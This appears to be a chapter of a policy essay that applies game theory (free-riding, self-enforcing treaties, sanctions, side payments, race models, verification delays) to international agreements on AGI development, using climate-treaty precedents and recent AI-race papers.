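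ITER's safety arrangements may be a better model for an AGI project than its construction schedule. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that France's nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in early 2022 because of concerns about radiation shielding. Seven governments shared the project, but one independent national regulator could stop dangerous work without waiting for them to agree. An AGI project could place each data centre under a local regulator with the same power, though an autocratic host could order its regulator to stay silent.

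### Who answers for failure

ITER also shows how shared control can make it hard to hold anyone to a promise. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) found that the estimated cost of the American contribution had risen by almost $3 billion since the project began. The US Department of Energy could not commit to a firm cost and completion date, partly because its estimates depended on an unreliable international schedule over which it had only limited influence. Congress was paying for a project whose American managers could reasonably say the delays were not all their fault.

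A safety check may go undone even when every government wants somebody to do it. Suppose that a check costs the government that does it 1 unit and is worth 4 units to every government, and that one check is enough. A government acting alone would always do it. When several governments decide separately, each is tempted to leave it to the others. If all do the check with the same probability, and none can gain by changing that probability, the check goes undone 6% of the time with two governments and 21% of the time with nine. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. A simple solution is to name the government that must do the check.

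Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a global public good could have a similar effect on the leading states and developers, even though they have the most power to prevent an accident. Blomquist and colleagues would start with local and national rules and keep clear lines of responsibility at each level. They also suggest matching the remedy to the task, since an international agreement is wasted effort for a measure that one organisation could carry out alone.

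A treaty could make each host government responsible for the physical security of its data centres, and the developer's home government responsible for testing before release. A third government could check the tests and publish its findings. If an accident followed, investigators would know whose work to examine first. The leading states would have to accept heavier duties than the rest, and the treaty would need to penalise neglect of those duties without letting the leading states veto the penalty.

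## Free-riding: who joins and who pays

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, but outsiders still benefit from much of what the members do. Since no world authority can force a country to join, economists ask which agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

### Four members out of ten

In the ten-country example, a contribution costs 10 and brings 3 to every country. Suppose some of the ten sign an agreement and do whatever is best for the members as a group. If only three sign, they would not contribute, because each would pay 10 and receive 9. If four sign, they would contribute, because each would pay 10 and receive 12, a gain of 2. The six outsiders would also receive 12 each, without paying.

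This agreement is self-enforcing. If one of the four left, the other three would stop contributing, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 2. A fifth country would get 15 − 10 = 5 if it joined, which is less than the 12 it already gets as an outsider.

The four members gain 8 in total and the six outsiders gain 72, so the world gains 80, compared with 200 if all ten countries contributed. The agreement may also never start, because every country would rather be an outsider and may wait for others to sign.

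The shortfall grows as contributions become more valuable:

| Benefit of a contribution to each country | Members | World's gain | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 35 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

When each contribution brings 6, two countries find it worthwhile to contribute by themselves, so the other eight can safely stay out. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most, because only severe penalties would then deter free-riding, and governments are often unwilling to impose them.

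### Small or shallow

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models to study treaties that no outside authority can enforce. He found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would do separately.

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives a simple version in which countries choose how much to contribute. In the case with the easiest numbers, each unit brings 1 to every other country, and contributing x units costs the contributor x²/2 after subtracting its own benefit. If an agreement has m members, the best contribution for the group is m − 1 units each:

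| Members | Units from each | Member's gain if it stays | Its gain if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

With four or more members, each member does better by leaving, so the agreement can have at most three. Making contributions cheaper or more valuable does not change this limit, because it raises the gains from staying and from leaving in the same proportion.

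An agreement can attract more countries if it requires less of each member. If each member counts the others' gains at only a quarter of their value, Harstad's formula allows up to nine members. Each would contribute 2 units, as in the three-member agreement, and the total would rise from 6 to 18. But the nine would do best by contributing 8 units each. Barrett similarly argues that free-riding can persist inside a treaty that every country signs, with every member doing too little.

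More countries have joined climate agreements with nonbinding targets than have accepted binding ones. Only 37 countries accepted binding emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, and one of them, Canada, withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, but each sets its own target, which is not legally binding. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization attracted 29 founding members to an agreement whose stated aims do not include the power to halt a member's AI development.

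The limit of three depends on strong assumptions: countries are identical, they can form only one agreement, they use neither penalties nor payments, and a country that leaves expects the remaining members to stay together. Harstad notes that larger agreements can last if countries expect one departure to lead to others. In the ten-country example, eight members would each gain 14. If one left, others would follow until only four remained. The first to leave would then gain only 12, so it would do better to stay. With eight members, the world would gain 160, twice as much as with four.

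Repeated dealings can also discourage free-riding. Suppose all ten countries contribute every year and threaten to stop forever if anyone cheats. A country that cheated would get 27 once and nothing afterwards, compared with 20 a year for cooperating. It would gain by cheating only if it valued next year's gains at less than about a quarter of this year's. But after one country cheated, the other nine could still gain 17 each by carrying on without it, so they would probably not carry out the threat. Barrett raises this objection to theories that rely on permanent punishment, noting that governments can renegotiate treaties and often do.

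### Penalties and trade clubs

When the other nine countries contribute, a country gets 27 by staying out and 20 by joining. A penalty of more than 7 for staying out would therefore lead every country to join.

Such a penalty usually grows with the number of countries that impose it. If each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's gain by 1, the outsider will join only once eight others have. If they reduce it by 2, four members are enough, because the outsider would gain 5 by joining and only 4, rather than 12, by staying out. Barrett explains that sanctions can turn the decision to join into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. The four-member agreement could then grow to include all ten countries if its members imposed the larger penalty.

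Nordhaus's climate club would charge a uniform, deliberately crude tariff on imports from non-members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that a tax based on the emissions from making each product would be very hard to calculate, since two identical goods from the same country may have been produced with electricity from different sources. Customs officers would have the same trouble with AI, because they can stop a shipment of chips but cannot tell whether an unsafe model helped to design a car. A uniform tariff avoids this difficulty, though Barrett warns that countries may see it as illegitimate and retaliate.

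A penalty also has to be credible, which is easier if the countries imposing it benefit from doing so. The Montreal Protocol banned trade with non-members in ozone-destroying chemicals and products containing them. Members had their own reason to enforce the ban, because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. The threat was enough that members never had to carry it out.

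Trade in AI services could work in a similar way. If careful developers lose customers to careless ones abroad, the careful developers' governments have a commercial reason to block the careless firms' services. Withholding chips is harder because the chip seller loses a customer.

Barrett contrasts the threat of retaliation in a steel dispute with the Kyoto Protocol's penalties. The World Trade Organization ruled against steel tariffs that the United States had imposed in 2002, allowing the EU to retaliate. The EU planned tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to take effect. Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the limit for that period needed the country's consent, so it could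 insist on one that was 130 tonnes looser. An AI treaty that punished violators by reducing the training they were allowed the next year would have the same flaw if they could veto that year's allowance.

Penalties for breaking the rules can also discourage governments from joining. In the four-member agreement, a government gains 2. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a later government will break the rules and incur a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 3 and it stays out. Barrett writes that governments may also weaken a treaty's obligations to avoid its punishments. He argues that a treaty has to secure participation, compliance and substantial action together, because pushing for one tends to weaken the others.

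Barrett and Harstad disagree about whether compliance is harder to secure than participation. Barrett argues that members that can deter a country from leaving openly can also deter lesser violations with smaller penalties. Harstad replies that a cheat may do better than a country that leaves, because the others keep contributing until they discover the violation. Harstad's concern seems more important for AI if governments can hide training runs. A member that secretly stops contributing gains 7. If the others have a one-in-four chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed 28 to deter it.

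### Conditional promises and side payments

A minimum-participation clause brings a treaty into force only when enough countries have joined. If the ten-country agreement required all ten, any country that refused would reduce its own gain from 20 to 0. But if nine had signed, they could each gain 17 by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the tenth could then gain 27. A minimum of four doesn't have this weakness, because three countries would lose by going ahead without a fourth.

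Governments have also made conditional promises outside treaties, but Barrett reports that these had little success. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before Kyoto, Europeans offered to cut emissions by 15% if others matched the cut, but settled for 8%.

Side payments can persuade some outsiders to contribute. An outsider loses 7 by contributing alone, while the four members together gain 12 from its contribution. Each member could pay it 2, for a total of 8, which would cover its loss and still leave each member with a gain of 1. If the members did this for all six outsiders, the world would reach its maximum gain of 200, with each member ending with 8 and each outsider with 28.

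But every country would then rather receive payments than make them. In Barrett's view, the payments under the Montreal Protocol shifted the problem, because rich countries had to be persuaded to pay for poorer ones as well as to cut their own production. The payments also made sanctions fairer, since poor countries could afford to comply. By July 2007 rich countries had put $2.27 billion into the protocol's fund.

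No division of the gains can keep all ten countries in the agreement voluntarily if each expects the other nine to continue without it. Each could get 27 by leaving, so they would need a total of 270 to stay, but the agreement produces only 200.

### What climate models found

Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues applied a similar test to the world economy in *The Incentives to Participate in and the Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They used WITCH, a model of the economy and climate in which regions act strategically, to examine which coalitions could keep greenhouse gases below 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2100, and whether those coalitions would last.

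Once the model allowed for outsiders' free-riding, only a coalition of virtually every region could meet the target. That coalition was profitable overall, so suitable payments could have made every region better off than with no agreement. But it was still unstable, because the gains were too small to compensate every region for what it could get by leaving while the others stayed.

The model left out some benefits of cutting emissions, such as the savings from ending fossil-fuel subsidies. Including them might have made the coalition more stable. Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues (2012), in *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, later found smaller coalitions that payments might hold together, but these could at best limit concentrations to about 600 parts per million. Lessmann, Weikard, Yang and other economists got more encouraging results when they compared several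 models. In most of the models, well-designed payments allowed self-enforcing coalitions to achieve much of what full cooperation would.

These numbers don't apply directly to AI, because an outsider that trains a dangerous system might cause a catastrophe by itself, while one that emits carbon adds to a gradual harm. But in both cases, an agreement can benefit everyone and still be one that some members want to leave.

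### What AI outsiders can lose

Countries outside an AI agreement still benefit if it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Members can put pressure on them mainly by denying them chips, models and profits. Forethought's Intelsat-style plan relies on this pressure to keep outside countries in good standing, which mainly means staying below the plan's training limit.

| Benefit | Who receives it | Can members withhold it? |
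|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Members | Yes, if the chipmakers' governments cooperate |
| Access to some of the project's models | Members and countries in good standing | Yes, while the weights stay secret |
| Trade in AI products | Members and countries in good standing | Only partly, because AI's role in a product is hard to see |
| A share of profits | Members and countries in good standing | Yes |
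| A promise not to use AI against a country's sovereignty | Members and countries in good standing | Yes, but withholding it is a threat |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | Everyone | No |

The plan addresses part of the free-riding problem by selling shares to members. They buy shares because they expect profits, and any extra safety is a by-product. This should attract more money than asking for contributions to protect the world, provided investors believe that AGI will be profitable.

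Most countries would give up little by staying in good standing, because they could not afford to train a model above the limit anyway. But they might dislike the terms, because Forethought's draft treaty would let only members buy advanced chips, and it counts Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, as advanced. A country that can buy such chips today might have to buy shares in the project to keep doing so. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, which would not be a founding member, so Forethought would need Taiwan to join later or to promise not to supply countries that break the rules.

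The benefits are least persuasive to the countries whose restraint matters most. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion, China, with roughly a fifth of the eligible population, would receive about $10 billion. Its government might consider that too little for giving up its most advanced AI development. China would also lose less than other countries if the project cut it off, because it has its own AI companies and is trying to build its own chip industry.

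### A chip coalition without every country

The Technical Governance Team at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a stricter agreement that would halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. The United States, China and countries essential to chipmaking, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, would have to join, but not every country would.

The plan relies on the small number of companies that make the important parts. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory these chips need. Members would gather their own chips in monitored data centres and refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, whose existing stock would gradually wear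 out and become obsolete.

Countries that joined could use the members' computing power for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with costs. Outsiders would face bans on their AI services. A country that moved towards superintelligence would first face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware. A departing member would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own data centres, and could face the same measures afterwards.

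These terms could make free-riding unattractive, but the team recognises that monitoring outsiders is expensive, especially at the start, when many countries are outside and few share the bill. Suppose monitoring each outsider in the ten-country example costs 2. With four members and six outsiders, each member would pay 3 for monitoring, more than its gain of 2. With five members, each would pay 2 and gain 3, so the smallest workable agreement would have five members. The team expects the United States, China and other large economies to bear most of the early costs.

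The team cites as a precedent the severe sanctions that most of the world imposed on North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. But North Korea kept the weapons, so the example shows that governments will impose a severe penalty, not that the penalty will work. Better algorithms could also weaken the controls. If a dangerous system needed 100,000 chips now and improvements cut that number by two-thirds each year, about 3,700 chips would be enough after three years. The team thinks a country with few chips would need many years to make up for the shortage this way.

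The proposal therefore depends on which governments join first. If the United States and China agreed, they could put great pressure on almost every other government to join. If either stayed out, the other would have much less power to exclude non-members. A government that stays out to gain power over the rest may also accept a penalty far larger than 7.

### What governments contribute now

Governments have paid for AI safety without a treaty, mostly through national institutes. In 2023 Britain committed an initial £100 million to the task force that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024 the US Congress made up to $10 million available for an American institute, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its own. These sums are only a rough guide to what each government spends, because they cover different periods and leave out safety research funded through other agencies.

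Olson's theory of free-riding predicts that the country with the most to gain will pay the most, but Britain committed much more than the United States, with an economy about an eighth of the size. In the earlier illustration of single-state provision, a $1 billion safety programme was worth three times its cost to a country the size of the United States, so a purely self-interested American government that accepted those figures would buy it and let others free-ride. The United States spent $10 million, which suggests that Congress saw less danger, doubted that more money would help, or expected companies to pay.

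Free-riding is a better explanation for small countries, which would gain so little from such a programme that they have good reason to let others pay for it, even if they take the danger seriously. Offering to match a government's spending is one way to tell whether it is free-riding or sees little danger. A free-riding government may accept because its money will achieve more, while one that sees little danger will probably still refuse.

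Support for the *International AI Safety Report* is a smaller contribution. Governments nominate experts to a panel that advises the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. According to a press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026), the second edition, published that February, had nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". Other counts give 33 backers in 2025 and 29 in 2026, but these totals probably aren't comparable. The 33 were 30 countries plus the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, while the 29 appear to be countries alone, which would be one fewer country than in 2025. The United States declined to back the second edition.

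The United States saved very little by ending its support for the international report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), panel members gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. American officials can still read the report as easily as anyone else, so the United States is using a public good that it no longer supports. But the small saving suggests that it did not withdraw its support to save money.

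### The coordination gap

Companies as well as governments have reasons to spend too little on preparing for accidents, because preparation benefits many people while its cost falls on whoever slows development or keeps emergency staff ready. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and give little attention to how companies, governments and operators of essential services would respond together if prevention failed.

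Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know how much was enough. The ten-country example can show why. Suppose a disaster will cost each country 30 unless enough of them contribute. If everyone knows that all ten contributions are needed, and the other nine countries contribute, the tenth pays 10 to save 30. If the number needed is equally likely to be any number from one to ten, each contribution lowers the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points. It then costs the contributor 10 and saves each country 3 on average, so every country faces the original dilemma again.

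A government may spend little on AI safety because it does not know where the danger begins, even if it thinks the danger could be severe. Research that located this threshold could encourage more cooperation than another appeal for contributions, unless it showed that the threshold was too high to reach.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and public agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. For example, a developer might state what it would do if a model copied itself outside the company. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Mengesha considers a binding global system unrealistic for now, so one country or two allies could start a registry.

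A good plan might earn a company public contracts or access to government computing power, which the authority can withhold. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they broke their promises. Mengesha recognises that some might file impressive plans they could not or would not carry out. A bond deters this only if the authority is likely to notice. If a company would save 15 by ignoring its plan, a bond of 20 is enough when discovery is certain, but not when the chance is one in two, because the expected loss is then only 10.

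## Restraint between rival powers

A free-rider on AI safety saves money, while a government that races to build AGI hopes to gain power over its rivals. In the ten-country example, a government that contributed alone lost 7 but was no less secure than before. If only one government stops developing AGI, it may later face a rival that can disable its defences. Each government therefore has reason to continue, both because it wants the advantage for itself and because it fears what a rival would do with it. Repaying the cost of its safety measures removes neither reason. Rivals could together supply mutual restraint, one of Barrett's five kinds of public good.

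### Three games

Suppose that states A and B each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races alone gains 10 in power, and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead and each wastes 2. A's payoff comes first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| A races | 10, −10 | −2, −2 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end with −2, when they could have had 0 if neither raced.

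Now suppose that racing might produce a system that nobody can control, and that this would cost each state 100, including the one that built it. The game then depends on how much danger one racer creates and how much a second racer adds. These are A's payoffs:

| Chance of losing control with one racer, with two | Both pause | A races alone | A pauses alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
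| 0%, 0% | 0 | 10 | −10 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5%, 15% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −17 | Chicken |
| 15%, 18% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −20 | Stag hunt |
| 15%, 25% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −27 | Pausing is always better |

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves first. In the AI version, each state would like to race while the other pauses, but would rather pause than join a race and add to the danger. Each therefore has a reason to appear unwilling to back down, and disaster is most likely if both really are unwilling.

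In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Like players in the minimum-effort game, each state needs assurance that the other will pause.

If its rival pauses, a state will pause too if the danger it would create by racing adds more to its expected losses than the 10 it would gain. If its rival races, the state will pause only if joining in would add more than 8 to its expected losses, because keeping up avoids a loss of 8. The belief that losing control would ruin the winner too can therefore end the prisoner's dilemma, but the states may still race.

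In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma but dispute the payoffs it assumes. They argue that racing raises several risks, that the prize may be smaller than supporters of racing think, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

A calculation in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows a similar change from one game to another as the risk of disaster rises. When players must be either always safe or always unsafe, only mutual unsafe development is stable below a risk of about 52%, only mutual safety is stable above about 92%, and either can last in between. The calculation assumes that the risk reduces only the unsafe player's payoff. Being cautious alone is less attractive when a disaster would also ruin the cautious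 player.

### How much safety a race leaves

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

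If rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. When the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then the same amount. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up gains by overtaking only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without being overtaken. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. At half that enmity, the same lead allows 0.6.

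With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger falls when there is less enmity between teams, when skill matters more relative to cutting corners, and, in most cases, when there are fewer teams. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take full precautions once the importance of skill, μ, reaches the level of enmity, e, multiplied by the number of teams.

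Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams don't know how close it is, because a team that learns a rival is close behind knows that caution could make it lose. This result doesn't necessarily count against inspections, because teams in the model choose their level of safety only once and so can't use the information to catch a cheat and respond.

Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that a disaster is never worse than defeat. At full enmity, a team values both at 0. Their model therefore doesn't fit governments that fear extinction more than subordination.

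### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

In a paper first circulated in December 2025, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals may deploy AGI even when each expects to lose by it, however bad the catastrophe would be. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each state. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

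Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The leader's advantage over the follower is πV − I. The catastrophe has dropped out, because both states suffer it whichever of them deploys.

If V = 100, I = 20, π = 80% and D = 1,000, the leader expects to lose 140 and the follower 200, so each state would rather lead. With the other values unchanged, each has a reason to deploy first when V exceeds 25, but deployment is worth its risks to the leader only when V exceeds 275. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper end of this range to 525 and leaves the lower end at 25.

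Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the case in which neither state deploys and each gets 0. Tan assumes that the race has begun and that the rival will deploy if it can. A state that expected its rival to wait would compare −140 for deploying with 0 for waiting, and would wait too. Tan's result is therefore best read as the bad outcome of a stag hunt, in which each state has already concluded that the other will race. The result also depends on a second racer adding no danger. If it did add danger, a state could reduce the risk by dropping out.

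A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to race. If it thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, leading cuts its expected loss from a catastrophe by another 100. This reason becomes stronger the more the state fears a catastrophe. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

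Tan proposes two ways to change the rivals' incentives. First, the winner could share the prize, V. If the follower received half, leading would bring no advantage, and in the example a share of about 48% would delay deployment until it benefited the two states together. Second, developers could post collateral that they would forfeit if they deployed an uncertified system. The ideal sum is 2D, which Tan admits nobody could pay if D meant global ruin. Smaller sums might restrain companies, but there is no authority above the great powers to hold their money. Sharing the prize would also be hard to enforce, because a state that had won overwhelming power could break its promise.

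### When pausing is in a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, concluding that a moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interests if losing control of it would be bad enough. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

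Two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses avoids that danger and may still win. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give these results:

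| Situation | Both race if C is below | Between the two values | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | Stag hunt | 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the uncertainty about who will win | 0.8 | Stag hunt | 2.2 |
| Equal states, loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | Stag hunt | 5.9 |
| One state well ahead, winner takes all | 1.4 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 3.6 |

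In the last row, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C passes 1.4, the leader is confident enough to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and his co-authors call this situation "Subversion".

Here, unlike in Tan's model, the risk of catastrophe deters a state from breaking a pause, because its own choice affects that risk. If both states pause, one of them eventually wins safely, but a state that breaks the pause brings back the danger that both had helped to remove.

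The assumptions that a pause removes all danger and that it only delays the prize both favour a moratorium. A government that expected a ban to last for decades would gain less from joining. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of safety institutes. But poll respondents do not decide whether to pause, and the institutes test models without stopping anyone from building them.

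### Pacing under threat of a race

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two profit-seeking companies could do this without government intervention.

In their model, each company can choose any speed from a complete stop to full speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

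The outcome depends on the hazard, which is roughly the yearly chance of disaster during a race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, because racing pays better even when both do it.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and a company gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival never stops racing.

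With α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are about 10% and 20% a year. If safety research sped up to three-quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 5% and 10%. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, so one country's published findings could help others hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results "might also apply" to the United States and China. The basic logic carries over, because a state can also slow down expecting its rival to race if it cheats. Some differences make restraint between states easier. A government could lose citizens as well as profits, so it should fear disaster more than a company should. States also compete for relative power, which brings β closer to α. The lower cutoff then falls towards zero while the upper one stays at 20%, so joint restraint becomes possible at lower levels of danger but still depends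 on each side's expectations.

Other differences make restraint harder between states. A company that falls behind in the model earns less but can always start racing again, whereas a state that falls far enough behind may be unable to respond at all. Pacing also requires the leader to wait while the follower catches up. A company might accept that to protect its profits, but a government that regards its lead as a defence probably would not.

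### Where the four models disagree

| Model | What each side chooses | When restraint is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up | The leader is far ahead and enmity is low, or skill matters more than cutting corners |
| Tan | When to deploy | The rival cannot deploy soon, or the winner shares the prize almost equally |
| Roussel and colleagues | Whether to race or pause | Losing control is much worse than losing the race, with trust needed at moderate costs |
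| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to advance | The hazard is high enough, and each side can see and answer the other's progress |

The most important disagreement is whether one state's restraint makes the world safer. If a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, restraint achieves nothing, however large the potential catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe strengthens the case for a pause only if the rival will pause too. Warnings about AI risk may therefore have little effect on a government that believes its rival cannot be stopped.

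Reducing the prize is a more reliable remedy, since it weakens the incentive to race in all four models. But it may not be enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacles to slowing down into impatience, the danger a racer imposes on others, and the contest itself. Sharing the prize mainly addresses the contest.

### What verification has to show

In the stag hunt with risks of 15% and 18%, a state should pause if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to pause too. At exactly 50%, it expects to lose 12.5 whether or not it pauses. Verification that raised its confidence from 40% to 60% would lead it to pause.

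In a prisoner's dilemma, certainty that a rival has paused does not give a state a reason to pause too, because it can still gain 10 by racing. Verification therefore works only by letting the rival respond to cheating. Suppose that the first game repeats every year and that, once cheating is detected, both states race from then on. A cheat gains 10 from one year of undetected racing and loses 2 in each later year of mutual racing. Punishment therefore takes five years to cancel the gain, which is too late if the cheat has an unbeatable lead by then.

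Inspectors therefore have to find violations quickly. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay. With the values used above, a discount rate of 30% a year and a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the longest delay that still allows pacing is:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Pacing fails with any delay |
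| 0.11 | 6 months |
| 0.12 | 13 months |
| 0.15 | About 3 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any delay |

These times would be much shorter if a lead could become decisive within months. They still show that states can tolerate slower inspections when they agree that the danger is high. States that think the danger is modest need very good inspections, and may be the least willing to admit inspectors.

Inspectors also have to look inside laboratories. The delay in the model arises because a company may privately have a more capable system than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay. A state would need similar access to its rival's large data centres, including military ones, and some assurance that it had found them all.

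Armstrong and his co-authors' warning about information applies to inspections. An inspector who reports that a rival is three months from AGI may start the sprint that inspections were meant to prevent. Inspectors would reveal less about who is ahead if they reported only whether each side had stayed below an agreed limit on computing power. This limited reporting works best while both sides are far from AGI. Tan expects verification to calm the early stages of a race but to set off a "breakout" near the end, when a laggard learns that it is about to lose. He would therefore combine inspections with a promise to share the prize.

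### Whether rivals should be members

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies. According to Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), members would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. The long-term hope would be for every country to join.

A coalition like this could probably agree sooner than a group that included China. Its members already cooperate on security, and fewer of them would want to block inspections of their own laboratories. By pooling chips and researchers, it might also reduce the number of competing projects and hold a larger lead. Both changes generally make a race safer in Armstrong's model. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, a state that is well ahead will pause even if its rival does not.

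At moderate values of C, the laggard responds to the leader's pause by racing. Excluding the rival may also increase enmity. Suppose a coalition raises the leader's advantage, Δ, from 0.2 to 0.3, but cutting off China raises enmity, e, from 0.5 to 0.9. The leader's safety level, Δ/e, then falls from 0.40 to 0.33 despite the larger lead.

Ryan also objects that verification needs access to the places where the danger is, some of which are in countries the coalition would exclude. Another objection is that rules are legitimate only if the people who have to follow them helped write them. Many developing countries have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, which leave them exposed to AI-assisted attacks, yet in Ryan's account Amodei's essay mentions them only as possible recipients of benefits. Ryan prefers the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic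 Energy Agency's safeguards, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

Including rivals does not guarantee verification. Ryan acknowledges that in 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and he concludes that governments should start work on verification early. A supporter of the coalition could reply that a treaty without inspections would restrain honest members while others cheated.

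The case for a closed coalition is strongest for sharing weights and secrets, while the case for including rivals is strongest for inspections and limits on development, so the two sides are partly arguing about different institutions. States can verify a rival's restraint without building AGI with it or giving it a vote on how their own system behaves. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty while they led opposing alliances. Democracies could develop AI together and negotiate limits with China separately. A coalition that planned to use its lead to dominate China would make such limits very hard to negotiate, because China would have good reason to treat a pause as surrender.

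### The US–China dialogue

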